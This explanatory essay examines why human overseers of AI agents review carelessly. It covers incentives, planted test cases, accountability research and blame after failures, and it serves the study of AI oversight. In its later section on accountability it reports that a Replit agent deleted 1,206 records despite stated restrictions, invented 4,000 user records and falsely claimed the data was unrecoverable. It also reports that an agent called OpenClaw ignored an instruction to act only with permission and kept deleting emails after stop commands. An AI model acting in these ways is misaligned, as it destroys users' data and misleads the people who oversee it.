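If agents improved until one action in 100,000 was bad, a careful look would prevent only 7 cents of damage on average. Skipping it would make sense for everyone, unless the action could do more than about $429,000 of damage. So a lack of careful review is an incentive problem only when review is worth more to everyone than it costs.

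### Users, contractors, maintainers and shareholders

A user who approves a command on their own laptop bears nearly all the damage if it wipes the disk. The same user may bear very little if the agent damages a database the whole company shares. If the company loses $10,000 and the user loses an afternoon worth $300 helping with repairs, s is 3 percent, and a careful look saves the user 21 cents on average. The user also has a stake in approving, because they want the task finished. The benefit of approving comes immediately and almost every time, whereas the damage is rare and may come later.

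A contractor paid per item has less reason to review carefully than the one in the basic example. Suppose the fee is $2, the queue never runs out, and a glance takes 20 seconds. A careful look takes 160 seconds longer, enough time for eight more quick reviews, so it costs the contractor $16 in lost fees. It prevents only $7 of damage, so the contractor would skip it even if they bore the whole loss. Hourly pay removes this penalty but doesn't reward careful review.

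Maintainers can have a strong stake in catching hidden defects in the code they accept, since they may spend years repairing them. A maintainer who plans to leave next month has much less to lose. Maintainers are also often independent of the person who submitted the change. Many of the practitioners surveyed about AI-written changes wanted to know who would maintain the code, presumably because the upkeep might otherwise fall to them. But responsibility for upkeep can also make maintainers too cautious, and they may refuse worthwhile features because they would have to maintain them while users get most of the benefit.

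Company shares are a poor way to give a safety employee a stake. Suppose an employee of an AI company holds $1 million of its shares and advises on whether to release a model. A delay would cut the share price by 2 percent and cost the employee $20,000. Releasing the model carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would halve the share price, an expected loss of $5,000. The employee is better off financially if the company releases the model, even if the disaster would do far more damage to the public than to the company. The share price can't fall below zero, so it never reflects losses greater than the company's value.

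For routine reviews, the shares hardly matter. If the company is worth $100 billion, a $10,000 loss costs this employee 10 cents.

Many employees who own shares would still give honest advice, but competition can influence the judgment even of those who own none. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, it is easy to do "motivated reasoning" and cut safety testing short to keep up with competitors.

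### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, have worked inside Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content. The evaluators are overseers in the sense that they can report what they find, though they don't approve each agent action.

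Their financial stake in Anthropic's success seems small. METR depends on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free computing credit from them. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But its reputation could suffer if it misses a serious danger.

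But METR can't do this work without access, which the companies control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the effects of this dependence. In the pilot it describes, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information, and each company could withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced this arrangement and made METR slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its experience shows that an overseer can be financially independent of a company and still depend on its goodwill.

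The October agreement gives METR firmer rights than that. Anthropic compared it to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't pick its inspectors. Reuters reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews them. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

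Dependence on access hasn't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In a review published in May 2026, before the evaluators moved in, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It is harder to predict whether evaluators will stay as critical after months of sharing an office with the people they assess. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, which should help the evaluators discover more but may make it more awkward to publish bad news.

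Charging for evaluations would create a different stake. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as part of an industry modelled on larger, established ones. Fees could pay for more evaluators than donations can. But if the company under review pays the fee and chooses the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please it. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting the fees and assigning the evaluators.

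### Giving the monitor the profit

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked how a firm should reward the person who watches its workers. People who work in a team are tempted to slack off, because each gets only part of what their effort adds. A monitor can watch them but might slack off too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the monitor the *residual claimant*, who keeps whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else.

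If the firm bears all the damage from bad actions, its residual claimant has an s of 1. In the example, a careful look then saves them $7 and costs $3, so nobody needs to monitor whether they review carefully.

This works less well when several people share the profit. Two equal partners each save $3.50 by looking carefully at an action, which is just enough to make looking worthwhile. With three partners, each saves $2.33, so none of them has a selfish reason to look carefully. In large corporations, the people who receive the profit usually aren't the ones doing the reviews. Fama and Jensen note that stockholders aren't required to have any other role in the organisation.

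Even a sole owner may not bear enough of the loss. If $6,000 of the $10,000 falls on customers who can't recover it, the owner bears 40 percent, slightly less than the 43 percent needed, so the owner does better to approve actions without reviewing them carefully.

The economist David Rahman raises another objection in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010). If the monitor decides whether workers have earned their wages and keeps any they didn't earn, the monitor gains by reporting that they slacked off. AI agents don't draw wages, so the problem is less serious for a company that runs its own agents. It returns if a supplier charges for each task its agent completes successfully and the customer judges success. Rahman makes clear that the objection assumes the two parties won't meet again, and a customer who wanted to keep using the supplier would have less reason to cheat.

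### Paying overseers to catch planted cases

Rahman proposes a way to motivate a monitor who owns nothing. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to check every night that the money in it matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays him a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, he can report one every night without opening the till, and he can do the same if the bonus is for reporting no mismatch.

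Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

Suppose that counting costs Bob $3 of effort and Ann takes money on 2 percent of nights. Under Rahman's formula, Bob gets $3 / 0.02 = $150 for reporting a mismatch on a night when Ann took money, and $3 / 0.98, or about $3.06, for reporting none on a night when she didn't. If Bob doesn't count, he earns $3 a night on average whichever report he makes. If he counts, he earns an average of $6 a night, which leaves him the same $3 after his effort. If both payments are slightly larger, counting is the better choice.

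The same method works for overseers of AI agents, with planted cases in place of the missing money, and the overseers need no share in the real damage. Suppose 2 percent of the actions in an overseer's queue are planted. Bob always finds a mismatch if he counts, but a careful look at an agent's action raises the chance of catching a bad one by only 70 percentage points. The reward R for each planted case caught must then satisfy 0.02 × 0.7 × R > $3, so R must be more than about $214.

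Rewarding only catches would be a mistake, though, because an overseer who blocked everything would earn about $4.29 per action without reading anything, while one who read carefully would keep only 43 cents after subtracting the cost of their effort. Deducting about $4 for each harmless action an overseer blocks removes the advantage of blocking everything. Bob's $3.06 for correctly reporting no mismatch serves the same purpose.

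If a real thief empties the till on a night when Ann hasn't touched it, her deal makes Bob lose his wage for reporting the theft. He will still report mismatches as long as Ann causes most of them, and similarly, about 95 percent of the bad actions in the overseers' queue would be planted. But a company that docked someone's pay for stopping a real fraud would soon lose its overseers' trust, so it should investigate each blocked action before deducting anything.

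Fewer planted cases require larger rewards. The table assumes that the ten overseers do 1,200 reviews a day, including the planted cases.

| Share of reviews that are planted | Planted cases a day | Minimum reward per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | $86 |
| 2% | 24 | $214 |
| 0.5% | 6 | $857 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | $4,286 |

The average bonus for an overseer who catches 80 percent of planted cases is the same in every row, at about $3.43 per review, or $411 for a day of 120 reviews. Planting fewer cases therefore saves reviewing time but not money, and it makes pay depend more on luck. If 0.1 percent of cases are planted, each overseer would see one about every eight working days. The company could reduce the fixed salary to offset the bonuses, since Rahman points out that raising or lowering everyone's pay by a constant amount doesn't change the incentives.

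Versions of this scheme already exist, though not all of them attach money to each test. Rahman describes how US airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and how police departments dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the full amount. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, occasionally gave workers images whose quality was already known. Anthropic also planted a command in its test of 1,053 people, but to measure how well they reviewed rather than to pay them for it.

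The weak point of planted cases is that they must stay secret. In Rahman's formal model, the owner tells a worker, Friday, to slack off now and then, and pays a monitor, Robinson, for noticing. If Friday tells Robinson about the instruction, Robinson no longer has to watch for slacking. A company can avoid this by having software insert the planted cases, so that no colleague knows where they are. But overseers can still warn one another about cases they have seen, or learn to recognise them by some detail.

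Overseers also have to trust the company, which saves $214 every time one of them misses a planted case and could be tempted to plant cases that are impossible to catch. In Rahman's version with two workers, the monitor's penalties go to the workers, so the owner gains nothing by lying about the tests. A company could similarly put unclaimed rewards into a fund for its overseers.

### Capacity, duty and needless refusals

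If 2 percent of reviews are planted cases, the ten overseers spend 72 minutes a day on them, a small loss if it gets them to read actions rather than glance at them. Creating the cases could take much longer. If a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to write a convincing one, 24 new cases a day would take eight hours, which is more time than one overseer spends reviewing in a day. Showing each case to all ten overseers would cut this to 48 minutes but make it easier for them to warn each other.

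Money may also be unnecessary, because many people do careful work out of professional duty. An overseer who would feel worse about skipping a check than about losing $3 will do the check without a bonus. Duty also has the advantage of not depending on how rare bad actions are or who bears the loss.

Some reliance on duty may be unavoidable. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers guardians who monitor one another in a chain, have no ethical motives and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours to avoid punishment. Under these assumptions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. An organisation with a limited budget therefore needs either a way to prevent such deals or some people who won't make them.

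A sense of duty doesn't give overseers more time, however. Nurses who double-check doses presumably care about their patients, but they still rarely check independently. Some overseers also feel less duty than others, but a manager can use planted cases to see who is conscientious, even if the company pays nothing for catching them.

Finally, a stake can make overseers refuse too much. Suppose blocking a sound payment costs the company $500 in penalties and lost discounts, while letting a fraudulent one through costs $10,000. The company is better off blocking a payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4.8 percent. An overseer who is liable for the full $10,000 but bears only $10 of the cost of a wrongful block is better off blocking above about 0.1 percent. If the chance of fraud is 1 percent, the overseer will block the payment, which costs the company $495 on average to avoid an expected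 loss of $100.

Organisations can face the same temptation. Akin and Heumann (2026) describe a US system that flagged transplant centres if their patients' survival rates fell below a threshold. Flagged centres faced a rigorous review and could lose their contract with Medicare, the public health insurance programme. A centre could improve its care, but it could also protect its record by turning away the riskiest patients. A company that makes overseers pay for the harm they let through can reduce this temptation by also making them pay a similar share of the cost of wrongful blocks. In the payment example, an overseer who bore half of both costs would block at 4.8 percent, as the company would want, and would still have enough at stake to make a careful look worthwhile.

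## Experiments on overseers' incentives

The best evidence that reviewers' incentives can change the quality of their reviews comes from Gujarat, India, where private auditors measure factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed how these auditors got their work and their pay. Researchers have also offered money to people who check AI output, with much less encouraging results.

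### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and writes a report. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing a client. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. Dishonest auditors could already lose their certification, but this wasn't enough to keep them honest.

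Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit;
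- in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. The table shows how often readings for airborne particles were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

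| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the particle limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a factory met the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

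About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely high readings under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

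Under the old system, auditors had a large stake in what they reported, but it rewarded leniency. The new system removed that stake and later added one that rewarded accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger stake always improves reviews. It also can't show how much each change contributed, because the new system combined several. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

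The bonus was also too small to explain the auditors' honesty by itself. Taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory charges, but the highest fee was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest. A purely selfish auditor would have skipped the measurements unless they feared losing their certification or future work.

It is hard to know how much of this would apply to AI agents. The auditors could measure whether a factory broke the limit, so the main problem was getting them to take readings and report them truthfully. Someone who approves an agent's dangerous command may not have realised it was dangerous. A bonus can motivate that person to read the command but doesn't give them the knowledge to understand it.

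Repeat checks would also reveal less about overseers than about pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe them as a good substitute for the planted cases that David Rahman proposed. They worked for pollution because violations were common. Under the old system, over 40 percent of the repeat readings were above the limit. Suppose the ten overseers in the running example, where one action in 1,000 is bad, spent 200 of their 1,200 daily reviews repeating one another's work. Those 200 would include a bad action about once a week, and the original overseer would have caught it four times out of five. The company could discover a missed bad action only about once every five weeks, so it would need planted cases to judge each overseer's accuracy.

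### What people have to answer for

Having to explain a decision can give an overseer a stake in it even when no money is involved. Psychologists studied this effect in people using automated aids long before AI agents existed, because pilots and other operators were relying on them too much.

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task that included watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.9 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that only the aid could be wrong. The aid still improved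 the overall score from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100.

In a later study, *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held people accountable for different aspects of their performance while they used an automated aid. People made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It therefore matters what overseers are accountable for, since an overseer whose manager asks only why the queue is so long has a reason to hurry rather than to check.

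In *Automation bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots' existing sense of accountability could also explain the null result, since a formal reminder adds little for someone who already feels responsible for passengers.

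*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a contrasting result from a small experiment in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

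*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. In the exceptions, people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. An overseer whose manager obviously wants the project finished knows which answer will please, so reporting to that manager may not encourage careful thought.

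Researchers also distinguish process accountability, where an overseer has to explain how they checked an action, from outcome accountability, where the overseer answers for whether the action did damage, however carefully they checked it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that process accountability usually does better in laboratory experiments, leading people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately and give up sooner on failing projects.

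Outcomes are also a poor guide to how well someone reviews AI agents. In the running example, an overseer who approves 120 actions a day without reading them lets a bad one through only about once every eight days. A careful colleague will sometimes miss one too, and if the careless overseer's mistake does little damage, the careful colleague may look worse for months.

Process accountability also has a weakness. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of the experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to find one they could defend to anyone. Real organisations usually tell people which procedure to follow. If a company requires its overseers to open the agent's log and write a sentence about it, they can do both without thinking about whether the action is safe. In the experiments, people who answered for their process may also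 have tried harder because someone seemed interested in their views. They were usually interviewed about their reasoning, whereas some of those who answered for outcomes only got a bonus.

Outcome accountability can work better for tasks that require people to judge a case as a whole instead of analysing it step by step. One such task might be recognising that a long series of individually reasonable actions has gone wrong. A company could combine the two methods by using planted cases to measure outcomes fairly and asking overseers to explain a random sample of their real decisions. The questioner shouldn't reveal which answer they expect. Patil and colleagues' work suggests that tone also matters, such as whether overseers are asked to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" or to "justify your views".

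### Paying people who check AI output

The largest recent experiment found no consistent benefit from paying for accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers each check ten figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether workers could earn a bonus for good performance, whether the first three figures were right or wrong, and whether workers who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one.

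People were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for any they rejected. Like the overseers in the earlier example who skip a check that isn't worthwhile for them, these workers had a selfish reason not to find errors. A company that makes overseers write a long report whenever they block an action may also make them more likely to approve wrong actions, and removing that burden could be cheaper than paying a bonus to offset it. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

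*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also tested a bonus for people who rated AI output. They could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting 80 percent of them right. The bonus didn't significantly improve their accuracy or stop them from relying too much on an AI assistant, and it reduced how much the assistant helped them.

Such a bonus depends heavily on luck. Unassisted raters were right about 68 percent of the time. Someone with that accuracy who completed exactly six ratings would need at least five correct to get the bonus, and would have about a 38 percent chance of doing so. Raising their accuracy to 75 percent, which might take a lot of effort, would increase the chance only to 53 percent. Paying for each correct rating would reward extra effort more reliably, though it wouldn't help raters who couldn't tell which answers were right.

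Higher stakes can make people rely more on bad advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI model that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. The analysis covered 52 people. One group read that the disease was mild and could lose a £1.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening, had to meet a stricter standard and could lose £4.50.

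People in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when they had AI advice, but they were no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. When they had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer a third of the time, compared with 42 percent in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Always following the AI would not have protected their money, because they would have been right 70 percent of the time, which was too low to keep any of the £4.50.

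In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were much more likely to stick with a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in the high-stakes group. One explanation Johnson offers is that people who couldn't verify their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure. The study was small, and it changed the bonus and the description of the disease together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an overseer who spends longer on an action is reviewing it better.

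Incentives designed to change behaviour do change it, though not always in a useful way. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people could earn a bonus for solving a case themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. The bonus cut a measure of their reliance on the AI from 0.452 to 0.101. However, they also relied on the AI less when it was better than they were, and some copied its answer and still collected the bonus. A company that paid overseers for every disagreement with an automated check would probably run into both problems.

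These experiments mostly used small bonuses and people with no connection to the work. Overseers whose jobs or projects depend on the outcome might behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found some support for this in earlier research. Of nine studies that found automation bias, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Four other studies, all using experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, found no automation bias. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive may largely explain the difference. But experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

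### How to separate a lack of stake from fatigue

Anthropic's experiment has a similar limitation, because none of its 1,053 testers had a project of their own to lose. They blocked few of the dangerous commands, and even fewer late in a session. Having nothing at stake could explain why they missed so many even early on, but they may also have misunderstood the commands or not expected danger. The decline during the session could be due to tiredness, but people with nothing at risk may lose interest before they get tired.

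Real users of Claude Code have projects at risk, yet they approve nearly all permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Owning the project doesn't make most people want to read every command. But it might help them notice a dangerous one, and the approval rate doesn't measure that.

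To separate stake from fatigue, researchers would have to vary them independently. Every participant could build a small program with a coding agent and answer 60 permission prompts. One prompt would show a command that would destroy the program, though, as in Anthropic's test, the command would never run. Researchers would randomly divide participants into four groups:

- stake, early: the participant keeps a $50 bonus only if the program survives, and the dangerous command appears at prompt 5;
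- stake, late: the same bonus, with the command at prompt 55;
- no stake, early: the participant gets the $50 whatever happens, with the command at prompt 5;
- no stake, late: the same guaranteed $50, with the command at prompt 55.

All participants would receive the same warning that agents sometimes run harmful commands, and only the rule about the $50 would differ. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a similar arrangement, in which only one of two groups learned that useful work could earn them £6. Researchers could pay everyone the full $50 afterwards, as Johnson did with the bonuses in the diagnosis experiment, and explain the deception.

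The bonus has to be large enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose a careful look takes 30 seconds, which a participant values at 50 cents, and raises the chance of catching a dangerous command by 70 percentage points. If one prompt in 60 is dangerous, looking carefully at every prompt pays only if the participant stands to lose more than about $43 for missing a dangerous command. A $5 bonus could therefore fail even if people respond strongly to incentives.

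The main outcome would be the share of dangerous commands that each group blocked. The table shows hypothetical results under three explanations. For people without a stake, it uses the rates of 17 and 5 percent from Anthropic's experiment.

| Explanation | No stake, early | No stake, late | Stake, early | Stake, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tire, and stake makes no difference | 17% | 5% | 17% | 5% |
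| People without a stake don't bother to read | 17% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Stake helps, but people still tire | 17% | 5% | 50% | 20% |

Researchers should also count how many harmless commands each group blocked, because people afraid of losing $50 might block nearly everything. After the session, they could show participants the dangerous command again and ask what it would do. A larger bonus wouldn't have helped anyone who still couldn't tell, because they would have needed more knowledge or a better explanation.

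With about 265 people in each group, or 1,060 in total, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a stake if it raised the early rate from 17 to 27 percent. Anthropic's experiment was almost exactly that size. Researchers would need more people to reliably detect whether a stake also slows the decline. If it raised the early rate by 10 percentage points and the late rate by 20, they would need about 450 people in each group.

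If the groups with a stake block fewer dangerous commands late in the session, they might be tired, or 54 harmless prompts might have taught them to expect another. To tell which, an additional group could take a ten-minute break just before the dangerous command. If this group blocked it more often than people who had worked without a break, fatigue would be the more likely cause. If not, a better remedy than breaks might be to plant dangerous commands more often, so that people stop expecting every prompt to be harmless.

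Losing $50 isn't the same as losing months of work, so a company might want to repeat the test with its own staff. It could randomly place harmless imitations of dangerous commands either in an employee's own project or in a colleague's project that the employee was reviewing. The stakes would be more realistic, but employees also know their own projects better. The company would have to give them time to learn the colleague's project first. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether they caught more commands in their own projects because they cared more or because they understood more.

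## Who answers for actions that few people oversaw

*Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. When an AI agent does damage, accountability therefore requires an identifiable person who can explain what happened and who will face consequences if the explanation is inadequate.

An organisation can have one of these without the others. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) cites a figure that only 28 percent of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. But identifying that person isn't enough if they know nothing about the action. The table shows how this might happen when an agent pays a fraudster.

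| | Easy to identify? | Able to explain? | Open to consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Yes, if it has its own account | Partly, from its logs | No |
| An overseer who approved the payment in a hurry | Yes, from the approval log | Barely | Yes, such as dismissal |
| The manager who decided how many reviewers to hire | Often not | Yes | Seldom |
| The company | Yes | Only through its staff | Yes, such as paying damages |

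An AI agent can't answer for its own actions because, as Kolt points out, agents don't by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison don't deter them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

### "The overseer approved it, so the overseer answers"

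An approval justifies blaming the overseer only if they knew, or could have found out, what the action would do, and had the power to stop it and the time to check it. The argument for holding approvers responsible is still attractive, because the log records their names and people who expect to answer for their approvals may take more care.

Not knowing is a poor excuse for someone who could have opened the agent's log and didn't. But sometimes an overseer can't see the danger from the action itself. An overseer might approve one command that copies a customer table, another that deletes the original and a third that renames the copy. Each command seems sensible, but the second destroys data if the copy is incomplete. Huang gives the example of a record with 47 approvals that doesn't show what the steps lead to.

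The power to stop an agent can also be weaker than it looks. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, but not to act without permission. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process by hand.

Some jobs hold one person responsible whatever the circumstances. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Such a rule prevents arguments about who was in charge, and it is fair to the extent that the person really has that authority. A pilot in command can refuse to take off, while many overseers of AI agents can refuse a single action but have no say in how many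 they must review or which agents the company runs.

The two overseers in the earlier example who did 420 reviews a day had only 51 seconds for each. If they recognise 20 percent of bad actions, and one action in 1,000 is bad, each approves a bad action about every three working days. A colleague who does 120 reviews a day and recognises 80 percent approves one about every 42 working days. Anyone who judged the overseers by the log would conclude that the busy two were 14 times as careless as their colleague, though much of the difference comes from their workload.

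Whether the two busy overseers should answer for these mistakes depends on why they did so many reviews. In the example, overseers chose their own reviews, so these two are partly responsible for taking on too much. A manager who could see the totals and did nothing shares that responsibility. If the company had set a quota of 420 reviews, whoever set it would bear most of the responsibility. Even then, an overseer who noticed that a payment was going to the wrong account and approved it anyway would have no excuse.

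The argument doesn't apply if the team reviewed a random 1 percent of actions and the harmful one wasn't in the sample, because nobody approved it. Of the roughly 119 bad actions that get through each day in that example, more than 118 never reach an overseer. The overseers should answer for drawing the sample honestly and reviewing it properly. The manager who decided to run 120,000 actions a day with ten reviewers should answer for the rest, and could have estimated the number of missed errors in advance.

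The manager may have a good explanation, for instance that nearly all the unreviewed actions were easy to undo. The manager may also argue that agents make fewer mistakes than the people who used to do the work. Naito replies that in fields where errors do severe harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate. If errors become ten times rarer while volume grows a hundredfold, there are ten times as many errors. The argument about fewer mistakes is much stronger if the agents do the same amount of work as people did before.

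A user may have deliberately let an agent run without approvals. Someone who read a warning and switched off the permission checks on their own laptop accepted a risk to their own files, but they couldn't accept a risk on behalf of colleagues whose shared database the agent then deleted. A user who kept the default settings made less of a choice, and the supplier that chose them has more to explain.

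Users can also set limits that the product doesn't enforce. Huang recounts how an entrepreneur spent days building software with a coding agent from the company Replit, and wrote key restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives. It also made up 4,000 user records and wrongly reported that the lost data was unrecoverable. It is fair to ask the entrepreneur why the agent had access to that data, but only Replit can explain why its product didn't enforce the restrictions.

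Vague instructions shift more responsibility back to the user. Kolt discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, which doesn't specify what methods the agent may use. Huang argues that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has granted the agent a licence instead of defining a task. By that standard, most open-ended uses of agents involve a licence. A user who grants one has a weaker claim that the agent exceeded its instructions, though this doesn't excuse a supplier whose agent does something no reasonable user would want.

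### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank that operators used to estimate it stayed full. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident much worse, but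 they acted on wrong information. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

The official definition of a working system can make this kind of blame almost automatic. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automation handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They misunderstood what was happening, and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that definition, only the pilot can have malfunctioned when a handover fails. An AI company does something similar if its terms of use make customers responsible for checking every action, however many there are.

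People can also blame the human operator before anyone has investigated the technology. Soon after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down before the crash and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

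Sometimes the machine or its manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients' lawyers sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the operators were not blamed partly because they had no way of knowing about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

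AI agents seem likely to produce moral crumple zones for the same reasons. Investigators can identify who approved an action from a log within minutes, but they may need months to find out why a model took that action or why a check failed to flag it. An organisation could reduce this risk by investigating the workload, the interface and the automated check before it names anyone. Elish's evidence doesn't show how common such misplaced blame is, since it comes from a few famous accidents and concerns public perceptions more than court decisions. Elish also doesn't oppose automation, which has made flying much safer.

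### When everyone can point to someone else

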